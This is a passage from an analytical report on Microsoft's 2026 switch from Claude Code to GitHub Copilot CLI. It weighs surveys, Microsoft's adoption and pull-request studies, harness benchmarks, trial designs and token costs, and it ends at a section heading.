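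Even so, none of these announcements attributes a change to feedback from Microsoft's engineers. At the February launch, GitHub (2026) thanked its users in general for shaping the product. Many large companies use Windows and Azure DevOps, and any of them could have asked for the same fixes. GitHub was also changing the program quickly before the move, releasing more than 30 numbered versions between 1 April and 14 May. It released 13 in the following month, though these tended to contain more changes. By late November it was testing version 1.0.118, according to Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

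The memo's claim is plausible, but the public record can't confirm it. A bug report from a Microsoft team, followed by a fix that cites it, would be much better evidence. Microsoft could also customize Claude Code considerably, so owning the product matters most when a team needs something that no setting provides. The writer of the March post, for example, had used Claude Code's hooks to build a four-stage safety check that they thought would be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

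### Designers and project managers

The move was probably harder for designers and project managers who had started programming with Claude Code, but there is little direct evidence. Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study of Copilot CLI adoption covers only people with software engineering job titles, and neither company has described how people in other jobs handled the move.

An engineer who loses an old conversation can still read the code, but a designer who built a prototype by describing it to Claude Code may have relied on that conversation to know what each part does and why. Asking Claude Code for a written explanation before the licence ended would have been especially useful for such designers.

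Undoing a mistake was also harder for them. A beginner may well keep a prototype in a folder without Git, where Copilot CLI's undo command did not work in May. In a folder with Git, undoing could delete files that Git was set to ignore, until GitHub fixed the fault on 5 June. Permission prompts are little protection for someone who can't tell whether a command is dangerous. The notes for GitHub's 23 July release, reposted as *npm @github/copilot 1.0.74* (2026), list a first-run screen that offers some help by inviting users to turn on a default sandbox.

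Other improvements arrived in the month before the 30 June deadline. On 2 June GitHub (2026) added voice input, which let users speak a request while holding down the space bar. Three weeks later GitHub (2026) released guided forms for adding MCP servers, skills and plugins without editing configuration files. A designer who waited until the last week of June would have found the move noticeably easier than one who switched in mid-May.

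Engineers could also avoid the terminal by using the GitHub Copilot app, a desktop program that shows a user's agent sessions, issues and pull requests in one window. Microsoft presented a preview of it at Build. In August, GitHub (2026) let users start work in the app from an Azure DevOps issue and call on the agent from a Teams conversation. For engineers who had tolerated the terminal only because Claude Code ran there, the app may have been a better replacement than Copilot CLI.

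## Which tool engineers took up and preferred

Warren's sources told him that Microsoft's engineers had come to prefer Claude Code to Copilot CLI. If they were right, the switch took thousands of people off the tool they liked better. Microsoft had asked engineers with both tools to compare them, so it could check this, but it has not published their feedback. The public evidence consists of anonymous accounts, a company statistic, surveys of developers elsewhere, and a large study of Microsoft engineers who had access to Copilot CLI but not Claude Code.

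### Accounts from inside Microsoft

Warren's sources described teams with access to both tools, which is an advantage over most of the other evidence. But no published user count or staff poll supports their accounts, and people about to lose a tool they like have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who don't mind losing it. Copilot CLI was also still a preview for nearly half the trial, so some engineers may have formed their opinion of it before GitHub had finished it.

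Later articles that called Copilot CLI less popular inside Microsoft, such as The Decoder's, relied on Warren's report. In the January newsletter that Digitpatrox reproduced, Warren had taken a similar view of the market in general. He wrote that no coding tool was best at everything, but that Claude Code was increasingly coming out ahead because both programmers and non-programmers found it easy to use.

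Microsoft's figure of 91% of engineering teams using GitHub Copilot is very weak evidence that engineers preferred it. The figure dates from November 2025, before the wide rollout of Claude Code, and covers the whole Copilot family, including the versions inside code editors. It also counts teams rather than people. In a company with ten teams of ten engineers, if only one engineer on each of nine teams used Copilot, 90% of the teams would be using it but only 9% of the engineers would.

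Warren's *How Microsoft's developers are using AI* (2025), which published the figure, also cites data from sources suggesting that the use of AI tools of any kind was closer to 51% in some parts of the company. Warren heard that executives were unhappy with how often developers used AI, and that adoption "isn't always organic". Some of the use of Microsoft's own tools may therefore have come from pressure, even before the company had a rival tool to compare them with.

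In a podcast interview in November 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attributed Claude Code's success to Anthropic's work on its model, not to the harness. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI-first product building is unforgiving', says Satya Nadella* that he said this work "then truly made the CLI the form factor", meaning that developers moved their work from the editor to the command line. He was talking about the industry rather than his own staff.

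Engineers who liked Claude Code mainly because it ran on Claude could keep most of what they liked when they had to switch, but those who liked the program itself could not. In October a Microsoft spokesperson said the company was directing staff to GitHub Copilot but engineers could still pick other models, according to Kanchwala's summary of The Information's report. The accounts of staff preference don't separate liking the model from liking the program.

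### Surveys of developers elsewhere

Of the outside surveys, *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (Orosz, 2026) favours Claude Code most strongly. Early in the year, 906 subscribers to The Pragmatic Engineer, Gergely Orosz's newsletter for software engineers, responded to the survey. Claude Code was the tool they used most. When asked which AI tools they loved using most, 46% named Claude Code, 19% Cursor and 9% GitHub Copilot.

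This question comes closer to measuring preference than a count of users does, but the answers depend on which tools people have been able to try. The respondents were also an unusual group, with a median of 11 to 15 years of experience. The questionnaire took 10 to 15 minutes and offered a detailed report on the results in return, so someone with no interest in AI tools would have had little reason to complete it.

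The results also varied with employer size. At the smallest companies 75% of respondents used Claude Code, but at large ones GitHub Copilot was ahead, and respondents there were more likely to name it as a tool they loved. Orosz attributed Copilot's lead to Microsoft's skill at selling to big companies and bundling its products. He also suspected that many large employers had not yet approved Claude Code. Sawers (2026) notes in *Developers love Claude Code, but Microsoft's reach gives Copilot the enterprise edge* that only about 140 respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees. Microsoft is that large, but Orosz's explanation doesn't fit it well because it had approved both tools for thousands of its staff.

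*Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (JetBrains, 2026) reports the opposite order. In JetBrains' January 2026 survey of more than 10,000 developers, 29% used GitHub Copilot at work and 18% used Claude Code. At companies with more than 5,000 employees, Copilot's share was 40%. JetBrains recruited mostly through Instagram advertisements that did not mention AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics. It then gave under-represented groups more weight so that the sample matched its larger annual survey on region, coding experience and familiarity with JetBrains products. The survey probably represents ordinary programmers much better than a poll of a newsletter's readers does.

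Even in that survey, Claude Code had the most satisfied users of any tool. Its satisfaction score was 91%, and it scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100 for how likely users were to recommend it. But many of those users had probably chosen Claude Code themselves, and people tend to be happier with a tool they picked than with one their employer chose for them.

By the summer Claude Code was ahead on use as well. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 developers between May and July, puts use of Claude Code at 39% and GitHub Copilot at 21%. For 31% of developers, Claude Code was the AI coding tool they used most. Microsoft was moving its engineers to Copilot CLI in the same months that developers elsewhere were moving to Claude Code. Opinions in this market go out of date quickly. According to Orosz's *Deepdive* (2026), published in February, the simple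 answer for a company eighteen months earlier was to buy a GitHub Copilot licence and open ChatGPT.

None of these surveys gives a separate figure for Copilot CLI. Developers count as Copilot users whether they only accept its suggestions while typing or run the command-line agent all day. The surveys show that many developers liked Claude Code, which makes Warren's report easier to believe, but they don't show how Claude Code compared with Copilot CLI.

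### Who tried Copilot CLI

Murphy-Hill and colleagues had much better data on Copilot CLI itself. They combined Microsoft's usage logs with its personnel records, so they could see who had never opened the tool as well as who had. For the half of their study on adoption, they started with every employee who had a software engineering job title. They then removed two large divisions with broad access to Claude Code, anyone else who held or had once held a licence, and anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January 2026.

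They followed the remaining engineers until 29 April and recorded initial use and retention. Opening Copilot CLI once counted as initial use. Retention meant using it on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with the first use, or about half the working days. This is a short test, so an engineer who used Copilot CLI every day for two weeks and then gave it up would count as retained.

The researchers compared engineers within the same week and the same broad division, so a company-wide surge of interest alone could not have produced their results. They report the results as changes in odds, where odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't.

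Suppose that, in a given week, 5 of every 100 engineers whose colleagues don't use Copilot CLI try it for the first time. Their odds of trying it are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. A 216% increase multiplies those odds by 3.16, to about 0.166, so the chance rises from 5% to about 14%, slightly less than triple. If the chance had started at 50%, the same increase in odds would have raised it only to 76%.

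| Engineers compared | Odds of first use | Odds of retention |
|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of skip-level peers used Copilot CLI, against none | +216% | +66% |
| At least a quarter of regular code reviewers used it, against none | +54% | Similar rise |
| Direct manager used it, against a manager who did not | +82% | +22% |
| Used Copilot in an editor on 60 or more days in the previous 13 weeks, against none | +83% | −12% to −15% at all levels of editor use |
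| Created two or more pull requests a week, against none | +34% | +31% |
| One grade above mid-level, against mid-level | +22% | Near zero |
| In first year at Microsoft, against 5–15 years | +11% | No clear difference |

The best predictor of whether an engineer would try Copilot CLI was its use in the previous 14 days by their skip-level peers, the people who report up to the same manager's manager. These peers may span several neighbouring teams. The obvious explanation is that engineers copy what they see working for their colleagues. Earlier research by Murphy-Hill found that programmers learn about tools effectively from one another.

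Another possible explanation is that engineers who like new tools end up in the same teams, which the researchers acknowledge they can't separate from influence. They also note that a manager's use might reflect an instruction to staff, spoken or not. The gap between the first two rows of the table gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. People who review each other's code know each other's work well, yet their use mattered much less than that of the wider skip-level group. That group's shared senior manager might have told all its teams to try the tool.

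Engineers who already used Copilot in an editor were more likely than newcomers to Copilot to try the command-line version, but slightly less likely to keep using it. If 50 of every 100 newcomers had kept using it, the reported drop in odds would mean that 46 or 47 of every 100 editor users did. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that this is because editor users already had a familiar tool to go back to. The effect is small, but it applies to many engineers, since Microsoft had offered Copilot in editors for years.

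Personal characteristics mattered less. Engineers in the two most junior grades had 13% and 14% lower odds of first use than mid-level engineers, and managers' odds did not clearly differ from those of mid-level engineers.

None of this shows which tool engineers prefer. The researchers left out engineers who could choose between Claude Code and Copilot CLI, so that everyone in the sample faced the same decision, which was whether to add Copilot CLI to the tools they already had. The data don't show how many of them would have chosen Claude Code if Microsoft had offered it. The other half of the paper, on merged pull requests, does include Claude Code users, but it measures how much code people merged, not which tool they preferred.

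### The 609 survey responses

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also surveyed attendees of Agentic Engineering Day, an internal event with demonstrations, tutorials and hands-on sessions on these tools. Two weeks after the event, the researchers asked open-ended questions about productivity, how people used any time they saved, and whether the tools needed more oversight. They received 609 responses, from which one researcher picked out common themes and representative quotations.

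Not every engineer was reluctant to give up Claude Code. Several respondents said they had been moving towards Copilot CLI since the event, and one had stopped using Claude Code altogether. Respondents also described both tools as "impressively good and only getting better".

The responses help explain why people switched and what they did with the tools, but they are not a reliable measure of how many preferred either one. People who attend a day of training on coding agents are probably more interested in them than their colleagues are, and those who then answer a survey may be even more interested. The respondents were also telling their employer about a product it sells. The paper doesn't give the date of the event or the number of people who changed tools. If the event took place in late April or May, some people may have left Claude Code because they knew they were about to lose it.

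One respondent thought the tools especially suited experienced engineers, who can break a job into smaller pieces and check the results. The respondent was less convinced that junior developers could use them as effectively. This fits the lower uptake among junior staff, but it is one person's opinion.

### From voluntary use to a compulsory move

The results on colleagues suggest that Microsoft would do best to move whole teams together, with managers switching first. When a division moves at once, every engineer soon has colleagues who use Copilot CLI and can help fix a broken hook or share a working setup. If peer influence explains the pattern in the study, this should help engineers try the tool and keep using it, although colleagues' use was a much weaker predictor of retention than of first use.

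The same pattern may not appear when the move is compulsory. First use means very little when people have no choice. If the pattern came from similar people working together, ordering a division to switch would not reproduce it. An engineer who chose Copilot CLI is likely to recommend it, but one who had to give up Claude Code for it may put colleagues off by complaining about missing features.

Engineers in the study were also gaining a tool, whereas those in Experiences + Devices were replacing one. Months of practice with Claude Code may have made Copilot CLI easier to adopt, since they already knew how to work with an agent in a terminal. But they would also have noticed its gaps by comparing it with Claude Code, and either effect could have been larger.

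Access to a tool does not guarantee regular use, even when the tool is popular. LeadDev's *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (2026) puts adoption of Claude Code at 78% but daily use at 50%, and it cites an engineering leader who saw engineers going around approved tools to find something better. At Microsoft, an engineer who disliked Copilot CLI could go back to Copilot in the editor, which was also approved, and Microsoft would still count that person as a GitHub Copilot user. To find out whether the switch had worked, Microsoft would have to compare how many days a week the engineers who lost Claude Code used any command-line agent in April and in July.

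## Whether the two tools differed in the code they helped merge

The only public comparison of the two tools' effects on Microsoft engineers' output favours Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9% more pull requests in the weeks they used it. The increase was 11.4% for engineers who used only Claude Code. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but there are good reasons to doubt that the tools caused it.

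The comparison comes from the half of the study that deals with output, measured as the number of Azure DevOps pull requests that engineers merged within 28 days of creating them. The researchers selected people who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout, regardless of job title, and removed those with unusually high or low counts.

### What adopters would have merged anyway

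The researchers first estimated how many pull requests the early users of either tool would have merged without it. They defined early users as everyone who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI between 5 and 11 January 2026. For comparison, they sampled engineers who never used either tool, randomly divided them into ten groups and calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per day.

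A statistical model then used the 461 days before the rollout to estimate how the adopters' daily average rose and fell with the averages of the ten groups. For the 115 days after the rollout, the model used the non-users' figures to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools. For example, if adopters had merged 1.2 times as many pull requests as non-users before the rollout, and non-users averaged 0.5 a day after it, the prediction for adopters would be 0.6. An actual average of 0.744 would be a 24% increase over that prediction.

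The estimate was 24.0% (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). It was 29.4% in February (17.7% to 44.4%) and 20.0% in March and April (7.4% to 35.9%). Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that the gain lasted, since both figures are clearly above zero and their intervals overlap. But the intervals are wide enough that the effect could also have shrunk by a third or more by the spring.

Anything that affected the whole company, such as a holiday, would also show up in the non-users' figures, so it would not distort the result. But a change that affected only adopters would distort it. For example, if many adopters worked on a product that shipped in March, the extra work would be counted as an effect of the tools. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025, when there should have been no effect. They got −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%.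 This supports the model's predictions, but it can't rule out something new that happened to adopters in January.

People who opened a new tool in its first week were probably more enthusiastic than average, so the 24% may not apply to colleagues who started in April. The estimate also pools Claude Code and Copilot CLI, so a company can't use it to choose between them. It is evidence for giving engineers a command-line agent in addition to the Copilot they already had in their editors.

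### The same engineer in different weeks

The next analysis avoids comparing adopters with non-adopters. It compares weeks in which an engineer used a tool with other weeks of the same engineer's work, using this model:

log E[*PR*(*i*, *w*)] = *α*(*i*) + *τ*(*w*) + *β*(*d*)

The left side is the logarithm of the expected number of pull requests that engineer *i* merges in week *w*. The term *α*(*i*) has one value per engineer and accounts for whatever stays the same about that person, such as skill, role and usual type of project. The term *τ*(*w*) has one value per week and accounts for whatever affects everyone at once, such as a public holiday.

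The effect of interest is *β*(*d*), where *d* is the number of days that week on which the engineer used either tool. *β*(*d*) is zero for a week without use and has separate values for one, two, three, four, and five or more days. Because the terms add on a logarithmic scale, a *β* of 0.14 multiplies the expected number of pull requests by about 1.15.

Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks with three days of use than in weeks with none, and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more. An engineer who merged four pull requests in a week with no use would merge 4.6 in a week with three days of use and about six in a week with five or more.

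Some of this increase probably arises because engineers work more days in the weeks when they use the tool. An engineer who works all five days has more chances to open the tool, and more time to finish pull requests, than one who takes Thursday and Friday off. Whole weeks of leave add to this bias. Suppose an engineer merges four pull requests in every working week, and one in ten of the weeks without tool use is a holiday. The average for weeks without the tool is then 3.6, so a tool with no effect would appear to raise output by 11%, which is about as large as the study's entire estimate for Claude Code.

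Murphy-Hill and colleagues accept that heavy-use weeks may have contained easier tasks, so they call the result an association and don't claim that more use caused more merging. They are partly reassured by an earlier Microsoft study. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 engineers for 43 weeks of 2025. It included the hours each engineer spent coding and browsing the web, and left out weeks with less than ten hours of computer activity. Engineers still completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it.

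Heilman and colleagues studied Copilot in code editors and excluded the command-line version. Their result makes it more believable that AI tools raise output, but it doesn't show which command-line agent raises it more. Their study also gives a reason to be wary of measuring use by days. They measured it mainly by the number of interactions with Copilot, because days of use are "largely a proxy for days spent coding". When they counted days instead, their top estimate rose from 40.5% to 54%.

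The gain also depended on who used the tools. At three days of use a week, mid-level engineers merged 21.3% more pull requests. This is higher than the 15.0% above because this version of the model assumes that every extra day has the same proportional effect. Junior engineers and senior managers gained more than mid-level engineers, and people who had been at Microsoft for a short or very long time gained more than those in between. The gain was especially large for people in their first year, though the researchers warn that new employees would be merging more each month anyway as they settled in.

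### Claude Code against Copilot CLI

To compare the tools, the researchers replaced *β*(*d*) with two yes-or-no terms, one for any use of Claude Code that week and one for any use of Copilot CLI. They included only engineers who had only ever used one of the two tools.

| Tool | Increase in merged pull requests | 95% interval | Engineer who merges four a week without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.4% | 9.4% to 13.6% | 4.46 |
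| Copilot CLI | 24.9% | 23.0% to 26.8% | 5.00 |

The paper describes Copilot CLI's lift as about 2.2 times Claude Code's. This is correct, but it makes the difference sound bigger than it is because it compares the increases rather than the total numbers of merged pull requests. In the example, the Copilot CLI user merges about half a pull request, or 12%, more each week than the Claude Code user. Over 13 weeks, that comes to 65 pull requests against 58.

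The table compares different people, none of whom moved from one tool to the other, so the 12% difference doesn't show that switching from Claude Code to Copilot CLI raises a person's output. If switching did raise output by that much, Microsoft would have had a good reason to do it whatever its engineers thought, because the gain would be substantial across thousands of them.

### Different people, used to different degrees

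Comparing each engineer with their own baseline accounts for the fact that some people always merge more than others, but not for the possibility that some may gain more from any agent. Microsoft did not assign Claude Code at random. If the divisions that received it had more mid-level engineers, or older code that is harder for agents to work with, their increase would be smaller with either tool.

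There is also no reason to assume that the Claude Code group is typical, because the analysis excluded engineers who used both Claude Code and Copilot CLI. This removed anyone who followed Microsoft's request to compare Claude Code with GitHub Copilot and used Copilot CLI to do so. The engineers who remained had either used only Copilot's older versions inside the editor for the comparison or not made it at all.

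Excluding people who used both tools also discarded the best available evidence on whether the tools differed. An engineer who used only Claude Code in February and only Copilot CLI in March could have served as their own control. The paper says the exclusion was meant to attribute each gain to one tool, and acknowledges that people who use several tools may differ from those who use one.

The whole gap between the tools could come from how many days a week engineers used each one. A week counts as "any use" whether the engineer opened the tool once or worked in it every day, although the same paper shows that the number of days makes a large difference. Two equally good tools could produce the gap if each added 50.1% in a heavy week and, to invent a figure, 5% in a light one. Claude Code users would then average an 11.4% increase if about 14% of their weeks were heavy, and Copilot CLI users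 would average 24.9% if about 44% of theirs were.

Even so, the gap would count in Copilot CLI's favour if engineers used it on more days because it was more pleasant to work with. But they could have used it more because managers encouraged it or because their jobs involved more coding. The researchers had the data to compare the tools at equal days of use, and the paper would be much more informative if it had reported that comparison.

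The analysis also does not separate the models that Copilot CLI users chose. Some of Copilot CLI's advantage could therefore be due to an OpenAI model, or to better models released during the spring if people started using Copilot CLI later.

The comparison counts all pull requests equally. A one-line correction to a help page adds as much as a change to twenty files, so a tool that encouraged people to divide their work into smaller pieces would look better even if they got no more done. Heilman and colleagues tested for this in their study of Copilot in editors. They found the largest increase, 70% in the weeks of heaviest use, among pull requests that touched seven or more files. The increase also remained when they left out pull requests containing only documentation and configuration files. Murphy-Hill and colleagues didn't report either check for the two command-line tools, although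 their study shared an author and a general method with the earlier one.

### A reversed ranking outside Microsoft

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a larger study of developers on GitHub, shows how much such comparisons depend on who is in each group. It combined public records with Microsoft's confidential data on Copilot use, covering more than 100,000 developers. The study matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, then compared how the two people's output changed.

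About five to seven months after adoption, Claude Code users were creating 145.5% more pull requests than before, relative to their matches. The increase was 21.4% for people who had adopted Copilot's agent mode, which mostly runs in code editors. On these figures, Claude Code's effect is nearly seven times as large as Copilot's.

This doesn't rebut the Microsoft result. The Copilot product is different, the adoptions date from 2025, and Demirer and colleagues warn that they can't separate a tool's effect from the kind of person who adopts it. They suggest that Claude Code attracted more sophisticated programmers. How they identified adopters probably exaggerated the difference. They identified Claude Code users by a CLAUDE.md file added to a public project, and people who write instructions for an agent have usually decided to use it seriously. They identified Copilot users by their first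 use of agent mode. They also required a pull request and a commit from that week, which show that the person was active but not that they were serious about the tool.

Another study of public GitHub data, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), also puts Claude ahead, finding that projects were significantly more likely to merge its pull requests than Copilot's. This result concerns the share of pull requests accepted, not the number each engineer produces, so a tool could do well even if engineers used it for only a few safe changes.

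### How the researchers explain the gap

Murphy-Hill and colleagues found their result surprising because developers generally rated Claude Code as the better agent. One of their two possible explanations is that engineers used the tools for different kinds of work. If engineers used Claude Code for long investigations and Copilot CLI for routine fixes, Copilot CLI would produce more pull requests without being the better tool. In that case, moving everyone to Copilot CLI would not produce the extra output, because the difficult work would still have to be done.

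The other explanation is that Copilot CLI suited Microsoft better. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI, but was only a customer for Claude Code. The researchers think organisational forces probably helped fit Copilot CLI to how Microsoft's engineers work. This is close to the argument in Jha's memo, and only this explanation supports the switch.

The timing weakens this explanation somewhat. The study measured only work on Azure DevOps, and its data end before GitHub made its changes for Azure DevOps repositories in May and June, so some of the tailoring the researchers have in mind came after the period in which they saw the advantage. Microsoft's teams could still have had better internal instructions and support for Copilot CLI in the spring, but the paper gives no examples.

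The researchers disclose that they work for a company that sells AI tools and owns GitHub. They say they were under no explicit pressure, but that their position may have influenced their questions, design and interpretation. They also finished the paper after the decision, since one of the models they used through GitHub Copilot for drafting and for writing the analysis code was Claude Opus 4.8. That model became available in Copilot CLI on 28 May, two weeks after The Verge reported the cancellation. This doesn't show that they favoured Copilot CLI, but it is a reason to want someone else to repeat the comparison, which outsiders can't do without Microsoft's usage records.

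There is no public sign that Microsoft's management based its decision on these figures. The quoted parts of Jha's memo do not mention higher output, though it would have been an obvious argument to make to engineers about to lose Claude Code.

### The two harnesses with the same model

If Copilot CLI were a much better harness, it should clearly outperform Claude Code when both run the same model on the same tasks. The best test of this, *BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026), also comes from Microsoft. It uses 101 bugs that Microsoft engineers had fixed in Business Central, the company's accounting and management software for smaller businesses. For each bug, an agent received the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and the bug counted as fixed if the agent's version passed the tests. Each combination of harness and model attempted the whole set five times.

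| Model | Result | Claude Code | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Bugs fixed, average of five runs | 57.4% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Bugs fixed in all five runs | 31.7% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Average time per bug | 205 seconds | 165 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Bugs fixed, average of five runs | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Bugs fixed in all five runs | 49.5% | 50.5% |
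| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average time per bug | 284 seconds | 314 seconds |

Copilot CLI fixed one more bug on average than Claude Code with Opus 4.5, and three or four fewer with Opus 4.6. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.728 and 0.075), although the second was close enough that a small advantage for Claude Code would not be surprising. Moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 made a clearer difference. It raised Copilot CLI's average share of bugs fixed from 59.8% to 65.1%, a statistically significant increase.

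This test is unusually relevant because it used Microsoft's own code and versions of the tools from January and February 2026, in the middle of the trial. But it covers only one kind of work, and half of the original fixes changed nine lines or fewer. The agents could also read the code but not run it, so they couldn't test a fix and try again as the agent did with auth.ts. Any advantage one harness had in using test results would therefore not have shown up.

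GitHub ran a wider comparison on several sets of tasks, including some inside Windows containers. It reports that, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, Copilot CLI completed about as many tasks as Claude Code and usually used fewer tokens. GitHub had an interest in showing that Copilot CLI was better, which makes it more significant that it claimed only a tie on tasks completed.

Independent researchers have found much the same with other harnesses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code and two open-source alternatives, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and found that no harness was consistently best. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code passed 95.1% of 391 tasks, mini-SWE-agent 93.1% and OpenCode 93.4%.

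Liu and Han also repeated runs with the same harness and nothing else changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did repeating a run. Many of the advantages that companies advertise for their harnesses may therefore be luck. OpenCode was an exception. It did 8 to 9 points worse than the other two harnesses with one model, and 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent with another. A harness can suit a particular model badly, so these results don't guarantee that Copilot CLI and Claude Code perform equally well with every model.

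These tests make it unlikely that Copilot CLI's harness doubled the gain in merged pull requests by being much better at writing code. It may still have had advantages that a benchmark doesn't measure, such as fewer approval prompts or an easier connection to a team's issue tracker. The tests also give Microsoft some modest support, because an engineer who moved to Copilot CLI and kept the same Claude model would probably have found it about as good at fixing bugs.

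### What a merged pull request is worth

Even a fair comparison of merged pull requests would not show whether the software got better. Demirer and colleagues measured the effect of agents like Claude Code at different stages of software development. Developers who adopted them wrote 741% more lines of code and created 65% more pull requests, but published only 20% more releases. People still had to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare each release, and the agents sped up those jobs far less.

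On public GitHub, a merge can be weak evidence that the code is good. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) examined 2,019 pull requests from Claude Code users and found that 95% were merged by their own author and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Merges at Microsoft are probably stronger evidence, since colleagues normally review changes to a product, but the study of the two tools doesn't report how careful those reviews were.

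The 12% difference between the tools looks too large to come from the harness alone, since both harnesses can run the same model and even a better model seems to change weekly output little. In Hua's main experiment, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and most of its users fell back on the weaker Opus 4.8. The share of their pull requests that they merged within a week barely changed. Hua also found that developers who switched to a newer Claude model when one came out merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than developers who did not switch, with an interval from −4.9% to 10.2%. The two studies cover very different workplaces, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

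There is less evidence on the quality of the code. A 2026 study by He and colleagues found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor produced code faster for the first two months. *Agentic Much?*, by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), summarises the study as also finding that warnings from code-checking programs and the complexity of the code rose over time. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a longer-lasting gain in speed. To explain the difference, they suggest that newer tools may be better, and that the average for a whole project falls as less enthusiastic people take up the tool. They did not measure complexity or faults at Microsoft, and they call quality the most pressing open question. If Claude Code's users merged fewer pull requests, their code could still have been better or worse than that of Copilot CLI's users, and nobody has published data that would show which.

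### A trial that would settle it

Microsoft could improve the comparison without a new experiment. For engineers who used both tools between January and April, it could compare each engineer's Claude Code weeks with their Copilot CLI weeks, matching the weeks by days of use and hours of coding. This would remove the differences between people, but it would not be conclusive, because engineers might still have chosen a tool to suit the task.

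A proper answer needs Microsoft to decide by lot who uses which tool. Whole teams should share a tool, since colleagues copy one another's habits and exchange setups, and the trial would need three groups:

- Claude Code with a given Claude model
- Copilot CLI with the same Claude model, the same reasoning effort and the same context window
- Copilot CLI with the models its users would normally choose

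Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the harness, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the choice of models. After about two months, the first two groups should swap tools so that each engineer uses both. Microsoft would need to leave out data from the first week or two after each change, when people are rewriting permission rules and repairing hooks.

The analysis should include everyone assigned to a tool, even those who hardly open it, because a tool that people avoid is worse for the company. Microsoft should count merged pull requests on both Azure DevOps and GitHub, and record their size, how long colleagues spent reviewing them, and how many the team later had to undo or repair. It should also ask engineers which tool they would keep.

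Trials of this sort have become difficult to run when they require people to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI speeds up open-source developers, and randomly allowed or forbade its use on each task. In an earlier trial, tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. In the new one, they took 18% less time with AI for developers who had taken part before and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Microsoft would have much less trouble, because everyone in its trial would have an agent and its records would cover all the work, not just the tasks people chose to submit. It also had thousands of licensed users, compared with METR's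 57 developers.

Microsoft could have run part of this trial with little extra effort as the Claude Code licences ended. It could have randomly chosen which teams moved in May and which moved at the end of June, then compared them in the weeks between. There is no public evidence that it did. A comparison over six weeks would mostly have measured the disruption of moving, so letting some teams keep Claude Code until the autumn would have been better.

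## What Claude cost Microsoft and how spending was cut

Microsoft has never published what it pays for its employees to use Claude. The best figure comes from The Information, which reported in October 2026 that Microsoft had expected to spend at least $1 billion a year on Anthropic's technology for its own staff, and had since cut that planned spending by more than a third. Ending the Claude Code licences in June probably explains only a small part of the cut, because engineers could go on using Claude in Copilot CLI at the same list price per token.

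### Why the bill was hard to forecast

A company that buys ordinary software pays a fixed monthly price for each person with access, so it pays $100,000 a month for 5,000 people at $20 each, however much they use the program. Token charges depend on how many people use the agent, how many sessions each person runs and how long the sessions get. Long sessions are especially expensive because every turn resends everything before it.

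Until spring 2026, flat prices hid much of this cost from customers. GitHub (2026) then announced that it would start charging for tokens on 1 June. It explained that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a Copilot user the same amount, and that it had been absorbing much of the extra cost of the longer sessions. A Copilot Business seat stayed at $19 a month and an Enterprise seat at $39, each with usage credits equal to its price. GitHub raised those credits to $30 and $70 for existing customers from June through August. Companies could pool their credits, set budgets for departments or individuals, and choose whether work stopped when the pool ran out.

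Anthropic had made a similar change. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing*, reported in April that a Claude Code seat would cost $20 a month and cover access only. Customers would also pay for every token and commit to a monthly sum based on Anthropic's estimate of their use. Existing customers would move to these terms when they renewed.

By August 2026, a budget based on Claude Code's mid-2025 costs would have been too small by a factor of three or four. In mid-2025, according to Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, Claude Code cost an average of $6 per developer per day, or $50 to $60 a month. By August 2026, Anthropic put the average at about $13 per active day and $150 to $250 a month. Costs rose because developers were using far more tokens, not because Anthropic had raised its prices. Its Sonnet models cost the same per token as before, and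 its Opus models cost a third of what they had.

Other companies' spending isn't much help in estimating Microsoft's either, because it varies so widely. Kanchwala cites an index by the payments company Ramp in which the median US business spent $11.95 per employee on AI in July 2026, while the top 1% spent a median of $7,400. She also cites a survey of nearly 400 businesses in which only 11% could forecast their AI spending accurately.

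### Uber's figures, often given as Microsoft's

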